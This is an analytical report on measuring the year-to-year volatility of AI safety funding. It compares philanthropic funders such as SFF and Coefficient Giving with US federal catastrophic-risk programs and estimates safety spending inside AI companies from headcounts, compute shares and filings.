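Researchers in other fields ask for more data. Bulíř and Hamann required at least eight yearly observations for each country. SFF only just meets that minimum, and Coefficient's announced totals don't. Even the intervals above may be too narrow, because they assume normally distributed changes. A field where one grant can be worth $160 million probably has more extreme years than a normal distribution would produce.

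### Counting errors that look like volatility

Suppose a funder gives the same amount every year, but an analyst's count of each year's total is typically off by 30 percent. In log terms, each total has an error with a standard deviation of 0.30 and a variance of 0.09. A yearly change is the difference between two totals, so if their errors are independent, the variances add up to 0.18. The measured changes would then have a standard deviation of 0.42, and this steady funder would appear more volatile than SFF.

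Short series make the problem slightly worse. Overcounting one year raises the change into that year and lowers the change out of it, so false rises tend to precede false falls. This raises the average variance computed from three changes from 0.18 to 0.24. Errors of about 23 percent would be enough to produce all of SFF's measured volatility.

SFF publishes its own totals, so simple counting mistakes are probably much smaller than that. Manifund recorded that in October 2026 SFF lowered its expected distribution for that year's Main Round by 2 percent, from $65.08 million to $63.64 million. Choices about what to include have a far larger effect. If the 2023 total includes Lightspeed Grants and the 2024 total omits the committee grants, the standard deviation of log changes is 0.62 instead of 0.38.

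A database distorts volatility when the share of money it misses changes from year to year. If it misses 40 percent every year, both totals in each change are too low by the same factor, so the log change is correct. Errors with a year-to-year correlation of 0.8 add only 0.036 to the variance, compared with 0.18 for uncorrelated errors.

The same reasoning applies to SFF's mix of causes, where a constant AI share, even a low one, would have added nothing to the log change. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at about 84 percent, up from between 66 and 76 percent of the main round in 2024. This shift adds between 0.11 and 0.24 to the log change for AI alone.

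An analyst with a good estimate of the error can subtract its contribution from the measured variance to get a better figure. Correcting for errors of 10 percent, for example, would lower SFF's standard deviation from 0.38 to about 0.34. The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the error, and an estimate that is too high can make the corrected variance negative. Cariolle notes that the average absolute deviation is less affected by measurement error than the standard deviation is, because it doesn't square the largest deviations, which is another reason to compute the arc change.

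### Comparing the same funders in the same money

A field's recorded total can rise because funders give more, because new funders appear or because old funders start publishing. Only the first two are changes in funding. The matched-funder change removes the third by adding up only the funders with records for both years:

matched-funder change = ln(their total this year ÷ their total last year)

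The hard part of computing volatility is deciding what counts as a record. Manifund's summary table of funders totals about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026, an increase of 227 percent. Many of the 2026 entries are plans or guesses, so this result illustrates the method rather than measuring the field.

Two funders, the Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund, have 2026 figures of $100 million and about $10 million but no entry for 2025. The blanks don't mean zero, since Astralis had already given more than $30 million in its first 18 months and GTR's parent foundation has supported organisations since 2023. Leaving both funders out reduces the increase to 208 percent. The OpenAI Foundation, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot are listed at zero for 2025 and a combined $306 million for 2026. Leaving them out as well would reduce the increase to 154 percent, but that would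 be a mistake for Lightcone Commons, which didn't exist in 2025, and BlueDot, which gave almost nothing that year, because their arrival is a real change in funding.

Closures need the same care. A mechanical matching rule would drop the FTX fund from the comparison between 2022 and 2023 and erase the best-known loss of funding in the field's history. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2007) faced a similar problem with company data in *Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates*. Their first measure required ten consecutive years of data, which excluded short-lived firms. Those firms tend to be the most volatile, so they built a second measure that included them. They also showed that a visible subset can be misleading. Volatility had been rising among publicly traded companies, but across the private sector as a whole it fell by more than 40 percent between 1981 and 1996.

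Inflation matters less for volatility than for growth. Adjusting for inflation subtracts each year's inflation rate, in log terms, from that year's log change. If prices rise by 3 percent every year, each log change falls by about 0.03 and the standard deviation stays the same. Even a jump in inflation from 3 to 8 percent moves one log change by only about 0.05, which is small compared with SFF's 0.38.

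Adjusting for inflation matters more when a budget hardly changes. At 3 percent inflation, the UK AI Security Institute's planned £60 million a year for four years would lose more than 8 percent of its purchasing power by the last year. Exchange rates can distort the result more than inflation does. Bulíř and Hamann found that exchange rates in their raw data were almost forty times as volatile as aid. To exclude currency movements, an analyst can compute each funder's changes in its own currency or convert every year's funding at one fixed rate.

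### How one funder sets the field's figure

Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about 80 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, but the last two combined gave 22 percent less. The year was therefore bad for a typical applicant to the smaller funds, even though it was one of the best for the field's total funding.

Davis and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a group's total when its members change independently of each other. Each member contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of its share. Squaring the shares gives the largest member much more weight relative to the others. In Manifund's table, Coefficient has 72 percent of the 2025 money. If all eight funders with 2025 giving were equally volatile and changed independently, Coefficient would account for 96 percent of the variance of the total.

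The formula also shows how much a field gains from having more funders. Suppose each funder's log changes have a standard deviation of 0.40.

| Division of the money | Independent funders | Correlation of 0.5 between funders |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equal funders | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Shares in 2025 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Expected shares in 2026 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

If funders' giving varies independently, the new money expected in 2026 lowers the field's volatility by about a fifth, because Coefficient's share falls to 54 percent. Most of that reduction disappears if their giving is correlated. Some correlation is likely, because funders share donors, pass on each other's money and may be exposed to the same AI companies. Nobody has enough years of data to estimate the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

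A volatility figure for the whole field therefore mostly reflects Coefficient Giving. It is appropriate for studying how much money the field receives. The median of the funders' separate scores is a better measure of how steady a typical funder is, because it gives Coefficient the same weight as every other funder.

### Which measures to report

No single measure is adequate, but three of the five work well together: the standard deviation of log changes, the average absolute arc change and the largest one-year fall. Steady growth raises the average arc change but not the standard deviation, so a high arc change with a low standard deviation indicates a funder that is growing fast and evenly. The largest fall is the loss most likely to hurt recipients. The standard deviation should always be reported with its interval and the number of changes used to calculate it. The coefficient of variation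 adds nothing useful for a growing field, and deviations from a trend are worth computing only with at least about ten years of data.

| Series | Changes | Standard deviation of log changes (95% interval) | Average absolute arc change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2021 to 2026 | 5 | 0.35 (0.21 to 1.02) | 0.32 | 14%, in 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 to 2026 | 2 | 0.22 (0.10 to 7.0) | 0.83 | None |

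SFF's largest fall is 14 percent here because the longer series uses unrounded totals for each grant round. For the whole field, the same three measures should be calculated from matched funders and reported both with and without Coefficient.

Where records allow, the analyst should repeat the calculation for payments. Bulíř and Hamann found that aid donors consistently paid less than they had committed, and that commitments were a poor guide to what recipients would get. In a follow-up covering 2000 to 2003, Bulíř and Hamann (2007) found that long-term commitments had become even less informative and that volatility had, if anything, worsened somewhat.

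Bulíř and Hamann divided the variance of aid by the variance of tax revenue, so a ratio above one meant aid was more volatile. The average ratio across their 72 countries was 3.94 when they measured both as a share of national income, but the median was only 1.10, because a minority of countries had extremely volatile aid. The result also depended on the unit. Aid was more volatile than tax revenue in 37 countries when measured against national income, but in only 23 when measured in dollars per person. Any ratio between AI safety funding and another field's budget needs to use the same years, stage of payment and unit for both.

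## Federal catastrophic-risk programs on the same measures

Four US programs can be compared with AI safety funders because each works against a different catastrophe and is budgeted separately. NASA's planetary defense program looks for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and tests ways to deflect them. Project BioShield buys vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) makes Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants to state and local health departments. The Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction program helps other countries secure or destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

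Federal catastrophic-risk programs differ too much in volatility to support a simple contrast between steady government and unsteady philanthropy. The regular budgets for BioShield, BARDA and CDC preparedness have barely changed in recent years. But Cooperative Threat Reduction lost 16 percent of its funding in 2025 alone, and NASA's program was nearly as volatile as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

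### The four series

The table gives each program's funding by fiscal year, in millions of dollars. A dash means the documents named below give no comparable figure for that year.

| Fiscal year | NASA planetary defense | BioShield | BARDA | CDC preparedness | Cooperative Threat Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40.5 | 255 | – | – | 581.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | – | – | – | 365.1 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | – | – | – | – |
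| 2017 | 60.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 76.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 157.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | 344.8 |
| 2023 | – | 820 | 950 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | 825 | 1,015 | 938 | 351.0 |
| 2025 | – | 825 | 1,015 | 938 | 296.1 |
| 2026 | – | 850 | 1,050 | 913 | 282.8 |

The NASA figures come from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, which compiled them from the agency's budget requests and congressional reports. They are closest to obligations, because NASA's requests report earlier years as contractual commitments, according to The Planetary Society's *Every NASA Budget Request, from 1961 to Now*. Dreier (2023), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, labels the updated series the same way. The NASA column stops at 2019 because Dreier's 2019 table has only proposals and projections for later years.

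The recent BioShield and BARDA figures are budget authority from the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs both programs. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) confirms the figures for the last two years. BioShield's 2014 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

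For CDC, the table uses the agency's whole preparedness heading, from Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). PHEP grants make up about four-fifths of that funding. They stayed at $735 million in 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), so the $25 million cut to the heading in 2026 must have come from other preparedness work.

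The Cooperative Threat Reduction figures for 2014 and 2015 come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). The 2022 figure is the appropriation in OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account*, part of a public archive of White House budget documents. The 2024 figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2025), and the 2025 and 2026 figures come from the Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026), the same publication under the department's new name.

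No row covers 2020 or 2021, when Congress passed most of its emergency pandemic funding, so the biodefense and CDC results reflect fairly ordinary years.

### Requests, renamed lines and moved programs

A budget document usually has one column for what the President requested and another for what the program received, and the two can give very different volatility figures. NASA's requests for planetary defense were $50 million a year from 2016 to 2018, then $150 million in 2019. Its actual funding grew more gradually, partly because Congress began funding an asteroid-deflection mission before NASA had formally proposed one. The standard deviation of log changes from 2014 to 2019 is 0.48 for the requests and 0.27 for the actual funding.

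NASA also renamed the program, which until 2018 was Near-Earth Object Observations, a small item within planetary research. It then became Planetary Defense, a major budget line, and absorbed the deflection mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which accounted for $98 million of the $157 million in 2019. Excluding DART raises the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.28, but it increases the largest one-year fall from 1 percent to 20 percent, because money for observations dropped in 2018.

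Moving a program between agencies can look like a cut. CDC's *Our Funding*, which lists appropriations for 2016, put the agency's preparedness budget at about $1.4 billion a year. That included the Strategic National Stockpile of emergency medical supplies, which has since moved to ASPR and had a budget of $980 million in 2025. Comparing the $1.4 billion with CDC's $938 million in 2024 would show a 33 percent drop, most or all of it due to the transfer.

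BARDA's figures have a similar problem. The 2027 budget request moves $105.7 million of staff costs to a new line, and ASPR restates BARDA's 2025 funding as $909.3 million to match. Comparing the restated figure with the original $1,015 million for 2024 would wrongly suggest a 10 percent cut.

### Emergency money

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs Cooperative Threat Reduction but has a separate main operating budget, in which mixing regular and supplemental funding produces a misleading drop. The agency's *Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019) lists $837.4 million for 2018 and $544.5 million for 2019, an apparent fall of 35 percent. But the 2018 figure includes $314.5 million of war funding, while the 2019 figure excludes $302.3 million. Counting war funding in both years gives a rise of 1 percent, or 4 percent if it is excluded from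 both.

Pandemic money was much larger relative to regular budgets. In fiscal 2023, the states and the District of Columbia received $659 million in regular preparedness grants from CDC and $4.92 billion in COVID-19 grants, more than seven times as much. If the regular grants stayed flat and the COVID-19 grants stopped in 2024, a series that included both would fall by 88 percent that year. Adding the heading's real changes for 2025 and 2026 gives a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 0.02 without the emergency money.

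The true figure is probably lower than 1.2, because emergency grants tend to decline over several years. Even so, CDC preparedness could be either the steadiest series in the comparison or by far the most volatile, depending on this decision.

Excluding the pandemic money gives a better measure of how steadily Congress funds preparation, since most of it went to a disaster already under way. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the pandemic laws also funded general public health capacity, such as modern data systems, which would be useful in the next emergency, so there is a case for including some of the money.

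BioShield and BARDA would need much less extra money to look volatile. If Congress had added a one-time $730 million in 2024, about 40 percent of their regular combined budget, their standard deviation from 2023 to 2026 would have been 0.35, the same as SFF's from 2021 to 2026.

### Multi-year money, calendar years and inflation

In 2004 Congress set up a $5.6 billion fund for BioShield's first ten years, similar to a very large multi-year grant and averaging $560 million a year. When that period ended, Congress switched to yearly appropriations and provided $255 million for 2014. Counting the whole fund in 2004 would leave the next nine years with no funding. Spreading it evenly over the ten years avoids that gap but still leaves a 54 percent fall in 2014.

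The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* (2019) reported that the switch had raised doubts about whether the program could be sustained. BioShield's budget has more than tripled since 2014, but the doubts were reasonable because companies need years to develop a drug that may have no buyer except the government.

Cooperative Threat Reduction has three fiscal years to obligate each year's appropriation, so its obligations change more slowly than its budget. Congress provided $344.8 million for 2022, and the program had $219.2 million of that left to obligate when fiscal 2023 began, according to OpenOMB. It had obligated only 36 percent in the first year, perhaps because the appropriation didn't become law until March. If that pace is typical, a 20 percent cut to a previously steady budget would reduce obligations by only about 7 percent in the first year.

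Obligations are closer to the commitments that AI safety funders report. Measured by obligations, Cooperative Threat Reduction would probably look steadier than it does in the table.

Outlays can follow a different pattern from either. The Congressional Research Service found that by May 2026 the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. That equals 63 percent of CDC's annual core public health budget, though the total covers all kinds of CDC grants and some of the money may date from the pandemic. CDC's budget authority was almost unchanged over the same period, so it does not reflect the funding these recipients lost.

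Converting fiscal years to calendar years makes federal programs look steadier. Three-quarters of each calendar year belongs to one fiscal year and the last quarter to the next, so the conversion averages two budgets. If NASA received the $160 million that the House proposed for 2020 and committed its money evenly through each year, the conversion would lower its standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.18 without any change in the program. Leaving each funder on its own calendar is better, even though the years don't line up exactly.

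Inflation has little effect on these standard deviations, but it turns some budget increases into declines in real terms. The combined budget of BioShield and BARDA grew by 7 percent from 2023 to 2026. With inflation of 3 percent a year, its purchasing power would have fallen by almost 2 percent.

### The programs beside the AI safety funders

The next table uses the same measures for every series. Means are yearly averages in millions of dollars. Cooperative Threat Reduction appears twice because the only earlier pair of consecutive years, 2014 and 2015, strongly affects its result.

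| Series | Years (changes) | Mean | Standard deviation of log changes (95% interval) | Average absolute arc change | Largest fall | Standard deviation with supplementals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | 2021–2026 (5) | 35 | 0.35 (0.21 to 1.02) | 0.32 | 14% | Not applicable |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024–2026 (2) | 506 | 0.22 (0.10 to 7.0) | 0.83 | None | Not applicable |
| NASA planetary defense | 2014–2019 (5) | 71 | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.78) | 0.27 | 1% | No supplementals listed |
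| BioShield and BARDA | 2023–2026 (3) | 1,838 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.02 | None | 0.35 with a one-time $730 million |
| CDC preparedness | 2024–2026 (2) | 930 | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.01 | 3% | About 1.2 if COVID-19 grants ended in 2023 |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 2024–2026 (2) | 310 | 0.09 (0.04 to 2.8) | 0.11 | 16% | No supplementals listed for 2025 or 2026 |
| Same, plus the 2015 change | (3) | 375 | 0.22 (0.11 to 1.35) | 0.22 | 37% | No separate figure |

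The entries with supplementals for biodefense and CDC are the hypothetical cases described above, not measured results.

NASA's planetary defense program and SFF are hard to distinguish by volatility. SFF's variance is 1.7 times NASA's, but if the two were equally volatile, a ratio at least that high would occur by chance 31 percent of the time. They differ more in their declines, since SFF's giving fell by 14 percent in 2025, while NASA's planetary defense funding never fell by more than about 1 percent in a year.

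However, the NASA series ends in 2019, so it may understate the program's volatility. The program's next large project was NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. *Funding for NEO Surveyor*, an advocacy paper from the Alliance for Space Development, describes major cuts to the telescope in 2022 and 2023. If those cuts reduced the program's total, its largest fall would be well above 1 percent.

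BioShield and BARDA give the clearest evidence that a federal program can be steadier than a private funder. From 2023 to 2026, SFF's standard deviation was 0.38, or 18 times theirs. If SFF and the federal programs were equally volatile and their changes followed a normal distribution, a ratio that large would have a 0.3 percent chance of occurring. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the percentage is only a rough guide because Congress often copies the programs' budgets from the year before, which doesn't fit a normal distribution well.

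The comparison of Coefficient Giving with CDC is less certain. Coefficient's standard deviation is more than 11 times CDC's, but each is based on only two changes, and a lead that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

Part of the steadiness in federal funding comes from a single year. BioShield, BARDA and CDC preparedness each received exactly the same amount in 2025 as in 2024, most likely because Congress funded 2025 with a stopgap law that lasted the full year. Even under that law, funding for Cooperative Threat Reduction fell by $55 million.

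Its larger fall, 37 percent in 2015, had several causes. Money for destroying chemical weapons dropped from $63.0 million to $15.7 million after the program had helped remove and destroy Syria's stockpile and finished its work in Libya. Money for stopping the smuggling of weapons materials fell by more, from $152.4 million to $40.7 million. The 37 percent figure also compares actual funding for 2014 with enacted funding for 2015, so additions during 2014 could have made the fall look larger.

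Cooperative Threat Reduction's low standard deviation for 2024 to 2026 can be misleading, like Coefficient's, because the program shrank in both years. The 2027 request would cut it again, to $221.3 million. If Congress agrees, the program will have lost 37 percent of its funding in three years with a standard deviation of only 0.10. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* attributes the proposed cut to a new defense strategy and a wish for allies to share more of the burden.

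The results above exclude the President's budget requests because they are closer to pledges than to commitments. Requests are a better guide to funding for some programs than for others. Congress provided exactly what the President requested for Cooperative Threat Reduction in both 2015 and 2026, but it provided 31 percent more than the 2026 request for ASPR as a whole.

The 2027 request would also cut BioShield and BARDA by a combined 22 percent, after adjusting for the staff costs that moved. If Congress accepted it, their standard deviation would rise from 0.02 to 0.14. A program can therefore have one of the lowest scores in the table and still face a large proposed cut.

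### Adjusting for size

Small budgets tend to vary more than large ones because a single project makes up more of the total. NASA's planetary defense budget doubled in 2019, mainly because of one mission. BioShield and BARDA spread a budget more than ten times as large over many drugs, vaccines and tests, so a project of that size would have changed their total by only a few percent.

If a budget consists of equal projects that change independently, its standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of projects, so a budget four times as large would be half as volatile. We can therefore compare two funders at the same size by multiplying each one's standard deviation by the square root of the ratio of its mean budget to a common amount. With a common amount of $300 million, SFF's standard deviation falls from 0.35 to 0.12 and NASA's from 0.27 to 0.13, which makes NASA's program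 slightly more volatile after the adjustment.

The square-root rule probably corrects too much. Congress can cut a whole program at once, and a private donor can do the same to a fund, so the parts of a budget don't change independently. NASA's history provides a rough test. From 2008 to 2014 the program averaged $15 million a year and its standard deviation was 0.36. Given the program's average size from 2014 to 2019, the square-root rule predicts 0.16 for that period, but the measured value was 0.27. A fourth-root correction, which is half as strong, predicts 0.24. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one program that was changing in other ways too.

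The next table shows how the ranking changes with each choice. Every row after the first two includes the 2015 fall in Cooperative Threat Reduction funding, except the row limited to 2024–2026.

| Choice or correction | From most to least volatile |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation, most recent run of years | SFF 0.35, NASA 0.27, Coefficient 0.22, Threat Reduction 0.09, BioShield and BARDA 0.02, CDC 0.02 |
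| Add Threat Reduction's 2015 fall | SFF 0.35, NASA 0.27, Coefficient 0.22, Threat Reduction 0.22, BioShield and BARDA 0.02, CDC 0.02 |
| Same years only, 2024–2026 | SFF 0.53, Coefficient 0.22, Threat Reduction 0.09, BioShield and BARDA 0.02, CDC 0.02 |
| Include CDC's COVID-19 grants (hypothetical) | CDC 1.2, SFF 0.35, NASA 0.27, Coefficient 0.22, Threat Reduction 0.22, BioShield and BARDA 0.02 |
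| Size correction, fourth root | Coefficient 0.25, Threat Reduction 0.23, SFF 0.21, NASA 0.19, BioShield and BARDA 0.03, CDC 0.03 |
| Size correction, square root | Coefficient 0.28, Threat Reduction 0.24, NASA 0.13, SFF 0.12, BioShield and BARDA 0.05, CDC 0.03 |
| Average arc change | Coefficient 0.83, SFF 0.32, NASA 0.27, Threat Reduction 0.22, BioShield and BARDA 0.02, CDC 0.01 |
| Largest one-year fall | Threat Reduction 37%, SFF 14%, CDC 3%, NASA 1%, Coefficient and BioShield with BARDA none |

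The order of the first four series changes between rows. SFF is first in some and fourth in another, and a federal program has the largest fall. BioShield with BARDA and CDC preparedness stay at or near the bottom unless emergency money is included.

Adjusting for size also weakens the strongest result. The 0.3 percent chance in the comparison of SFF with BioShield and BARDA rises to about 2 percent with the fourth-root correction and about 12 percent with the square-root correction. The federal pair is probably still steadier, but a large part of the 18-fold gap could come from comparing a fund of about $43 million a year with programs worth $1.8 billion.

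### Adjusting for age

AI safety funding is young, and new programs often grow in jumps, as NASA's program did in its early years. The program's budget grew by an average of 52 percent a year from 2008 to 2014, then by 31 percent a year through 2019, and the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.27. In 2014 the program still had only one full-time employee overseeing it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

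Dreier links two of the early jumps to NASA's plans for human spaceflight. The agency asked for more money to search for asteroids when it wanted to send astronauts to one, and again when it planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. He also suspects that Congress took an interest in DART partly because it would bring work to a laboratory in Maryland. NASA's funding therefore also depended on outside factors, though these differed from the stock prices and personal fortunes behind much AI safety philanthropy.

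Including SFF's first years makes the comparison of young programs fairer. SFF's standard deviation was 0.53 from 2019 to 2026, compared with 0.32 for NASA's program from 2008 to 2019. Chance would produce a gap that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time, so youth explains some of SFF's volatility but probably not all of it. However, part of the early growth in SFF's total came from having only one grant round in its first year.

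Cooperative Threat Reduction is the oldest of the four programs, yet it had the two largest falls in the federal series. It dates to a 1991 law and began with $400 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Its original task was to secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. That task has changed as governments and threats have changed, and the budget has changed with it.

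### One program against one funder

Federal funding looks steadier when programs are added together than it would to anyone applying to only one of them. The combined budget for BioShield, BARDA, CDC preparedness and Cooperative Threat Reduction fell by less than 2 percent in 2025, even though Cooperative Threat Reduction lost 16 percent. From 2024 to 2026, the combined budget had a standard deviation of 0.02. Coefficient and SFF together had a standard deviation of 0.28, because their combined giving grew by 85 percent in 2025 and 176 percent in 2026.

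Comparing 0.28 with 0.02 would set nearly all the large private giving in one field against several federal programs in three fields. Comparing one program with one funder is better but still imperfect. Cooperative Threat Reduction was only part of an effort that cost over $1 billion a year across the Defense, Energy and State departments by 2012, so a cut to the Defense account could partly reflect work moving elsewhere. Coefficient, by contrast, supports a large share of the AI safety field, and many of its recipients have no comparable funder to turn to.

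All four federal programs still exist, as do Coefficient and SFF, and choosing survivors affects the results on both sides. Adding the FTX Future Fund would give the private side a fall of 100 percent, and adding the Long-Term Future Fund would give it one of about 80 percent before that fund closed. Small federal lines can also disappear. ASPR's budget included $15 million in 2025 for a unit that coordinated the health department's emergency operations and nothing in 2026, an arc change of −2, the same as FTX's. Two even smaller lines in the same budget, for a volunteer medical corps and for new response technology, did not change between the two years.

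## Safety spending inside AI companies

None of the private funding series measured so far includes what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, computing and monitoring. That spending is probably large by now. A rough calculation from Anthropic's 2026 figures suggests that it spends $270 million to $800 million a year on safety computing alone. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the field in 2025. Including company spending of that size could make the field's measured total much more or much less volatile.

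### Why companies' spending is hard to count

A grant usually has a stated purpose, but a salary can pay for work that serves several purposes. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably lowers the risk that it will act against its operators' wishes and makes the model easier to sell. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons reduces the risk of a catastrophe and protects the company from lawsuits. Companies have no agreed rule for dividing such costs, so two of them could do identical work and report very different amounts of safety spending.

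Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule for classifying computing jobs. Any job that makes models even slightly more capable would count as capabilities work rather than safety work, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that the line is hard to define and has many edge cases. In their hypothetical company report, research with little effect on capabilities uses 4 percent of all computing, and classifiers that check for misuse use another 4 percent. Counting the classifiers as safety work would double the safety figure to 8 percent.

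Monitoring could change the total even more. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Covering a tenth of the company's computing would add 2 percent to its total computing bill, and covering half would add 10 percent. OpenAI also stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay may have cost more than the monitoring, but it wouldn't appear in a safety budget because lost time isn't spending.

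### Headcount times cost

The oldest way to estimate company spending is to multiply the number of safety researchers by the cost of each. AI Impacts assumed $300,000 a year per researcher, including overheads and computing, and called the figure very loose. It estimated that at the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5 each. At that rate, the three teams would have cost $1.2–2.1 million a year. Actual spending in 2016 was lower, because most of DeepMind's new researchers arrived at the end of the year.

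The compiler of the 2024 grant tally made a similar estimate for 2023, using separate assumptions for each of four companies. The fourth is Conjecture, a London startup.

| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person, $ | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | 400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | 600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | 600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | 300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |
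| All four | 25–95 | – | 32 (range 19–54) |

The $32 million estimate is based on a cost per person of roughly twice the salary. That multiplier comes from the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. Using the Institute's ratio for every company would lower the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to $53 million. Neither nonprofit is a good guide to a company that trains the largest models, and the compiler thought the estimate was probably too low because companies spend more on computing.

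The overall range is also too narrow. The four low figures add up to $12 million and the high ones to $73 million. The published range of $19–54 million is tighter because errors at different companies partly cancel in the calculation. But if the multiplier is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction at every company.

Estimating spending for 2025 or 2026 requires current headcounts, which companies seldom publish on a comparable basis. The next table therefore shows the yearly cost in millions of dollars based on assumed headcounts.

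| Safety staff at all companies (assumed) | $600,000 each | $1 million each | $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 300 | 180 | 300 | 600 |
| 600 | 360 | 600 | 1,200 |

The staff count in the first row is just above the top of the 2023 range, and the first column uses the highest cost per person from that same estimate. The last column allows for much higher pay and heavy use of computing. The results differ by a factor of 20, so the table can't establish how much was spent in either year, and it is even less useful for measuring change. An analyst who assumed 300 staff in 2025 and 600 in 2026 would report a doubling of spending that came entirely from those assumptions.

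Even with better headcounts, estimation error could look like volatility. If the 2023 range is a 90 percent interval, the estimate has a typical error of 0.32 in log terms. If errors of that size were independent from year to year, perfectly steady spending would have a measured volatility of 0.45, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 0.35. Using the same multiplier and the same definition of a safety researcher every year could lower that to 0.20, if it raised the correlation between consecutive years' errors to 0.8.

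Headcount is also becoming a poorer guide to how much work gets done. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Software also does most of the monitoring. It checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents that month. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Most of the cost must be computing, which a multiplier based on two small nonprofits hardly captures.

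### What shares of computing can show

Computing leaves better records than staff time does. Anthropic called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). To convert a share into an amount of money, an analyst needs to know the total and the period it covers.

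In July 2023, OpenAI made its best-known safety promise, which was to dedicate 20 percent of the computing it had secured to date, over the next four years, to its new Superalignment team. The team was to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. It is unclear whether the team would get that amount of computing every year or in total over the four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year at that point and doubled its capacity every year. If the team received 20 units every year, its share would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If it received 20 units in total, spread evenly, its share would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

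OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge isn't a measure of spending. The company dissolved the team it was meant for in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. A series that applied the 20 percent through 2027 would include three years of computing for a team that no longer existed.

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An estimate of actual use is much better evidence than a promise, but this one covers only eight days. If safety work used 6 of 100 units of computing in that period, and a large training run then added 50 units to the total, the safety share would drop to 4 percent with no cut in safety work. A company that paused its largest run, as OpenAI did in August, could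 report a higher share without doing more safety work.

The share is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. IT之家 reported that Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs far less computing than training a leading model, so the percentage doesn't directly measure the company's overall effort. For example, studying how an existing model works may take many researchers but few chips.

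Outside estimates can supply the total needed to convert a percentage into an amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Its estimates combine research, training and running models for customers, so they don't show safety work separately. Multiplying the estimate for Anthropic by 6 percent would also be a mistake, because the 6 percent applies only to research and development.

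### Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This duty leaves the balance to the directors and sets no minimum safety budget.

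Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This is the most useful number for estimating safety spending, but it doesn't list safety work separately and also covers a very large customer business. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense but not to divide it by purpose.

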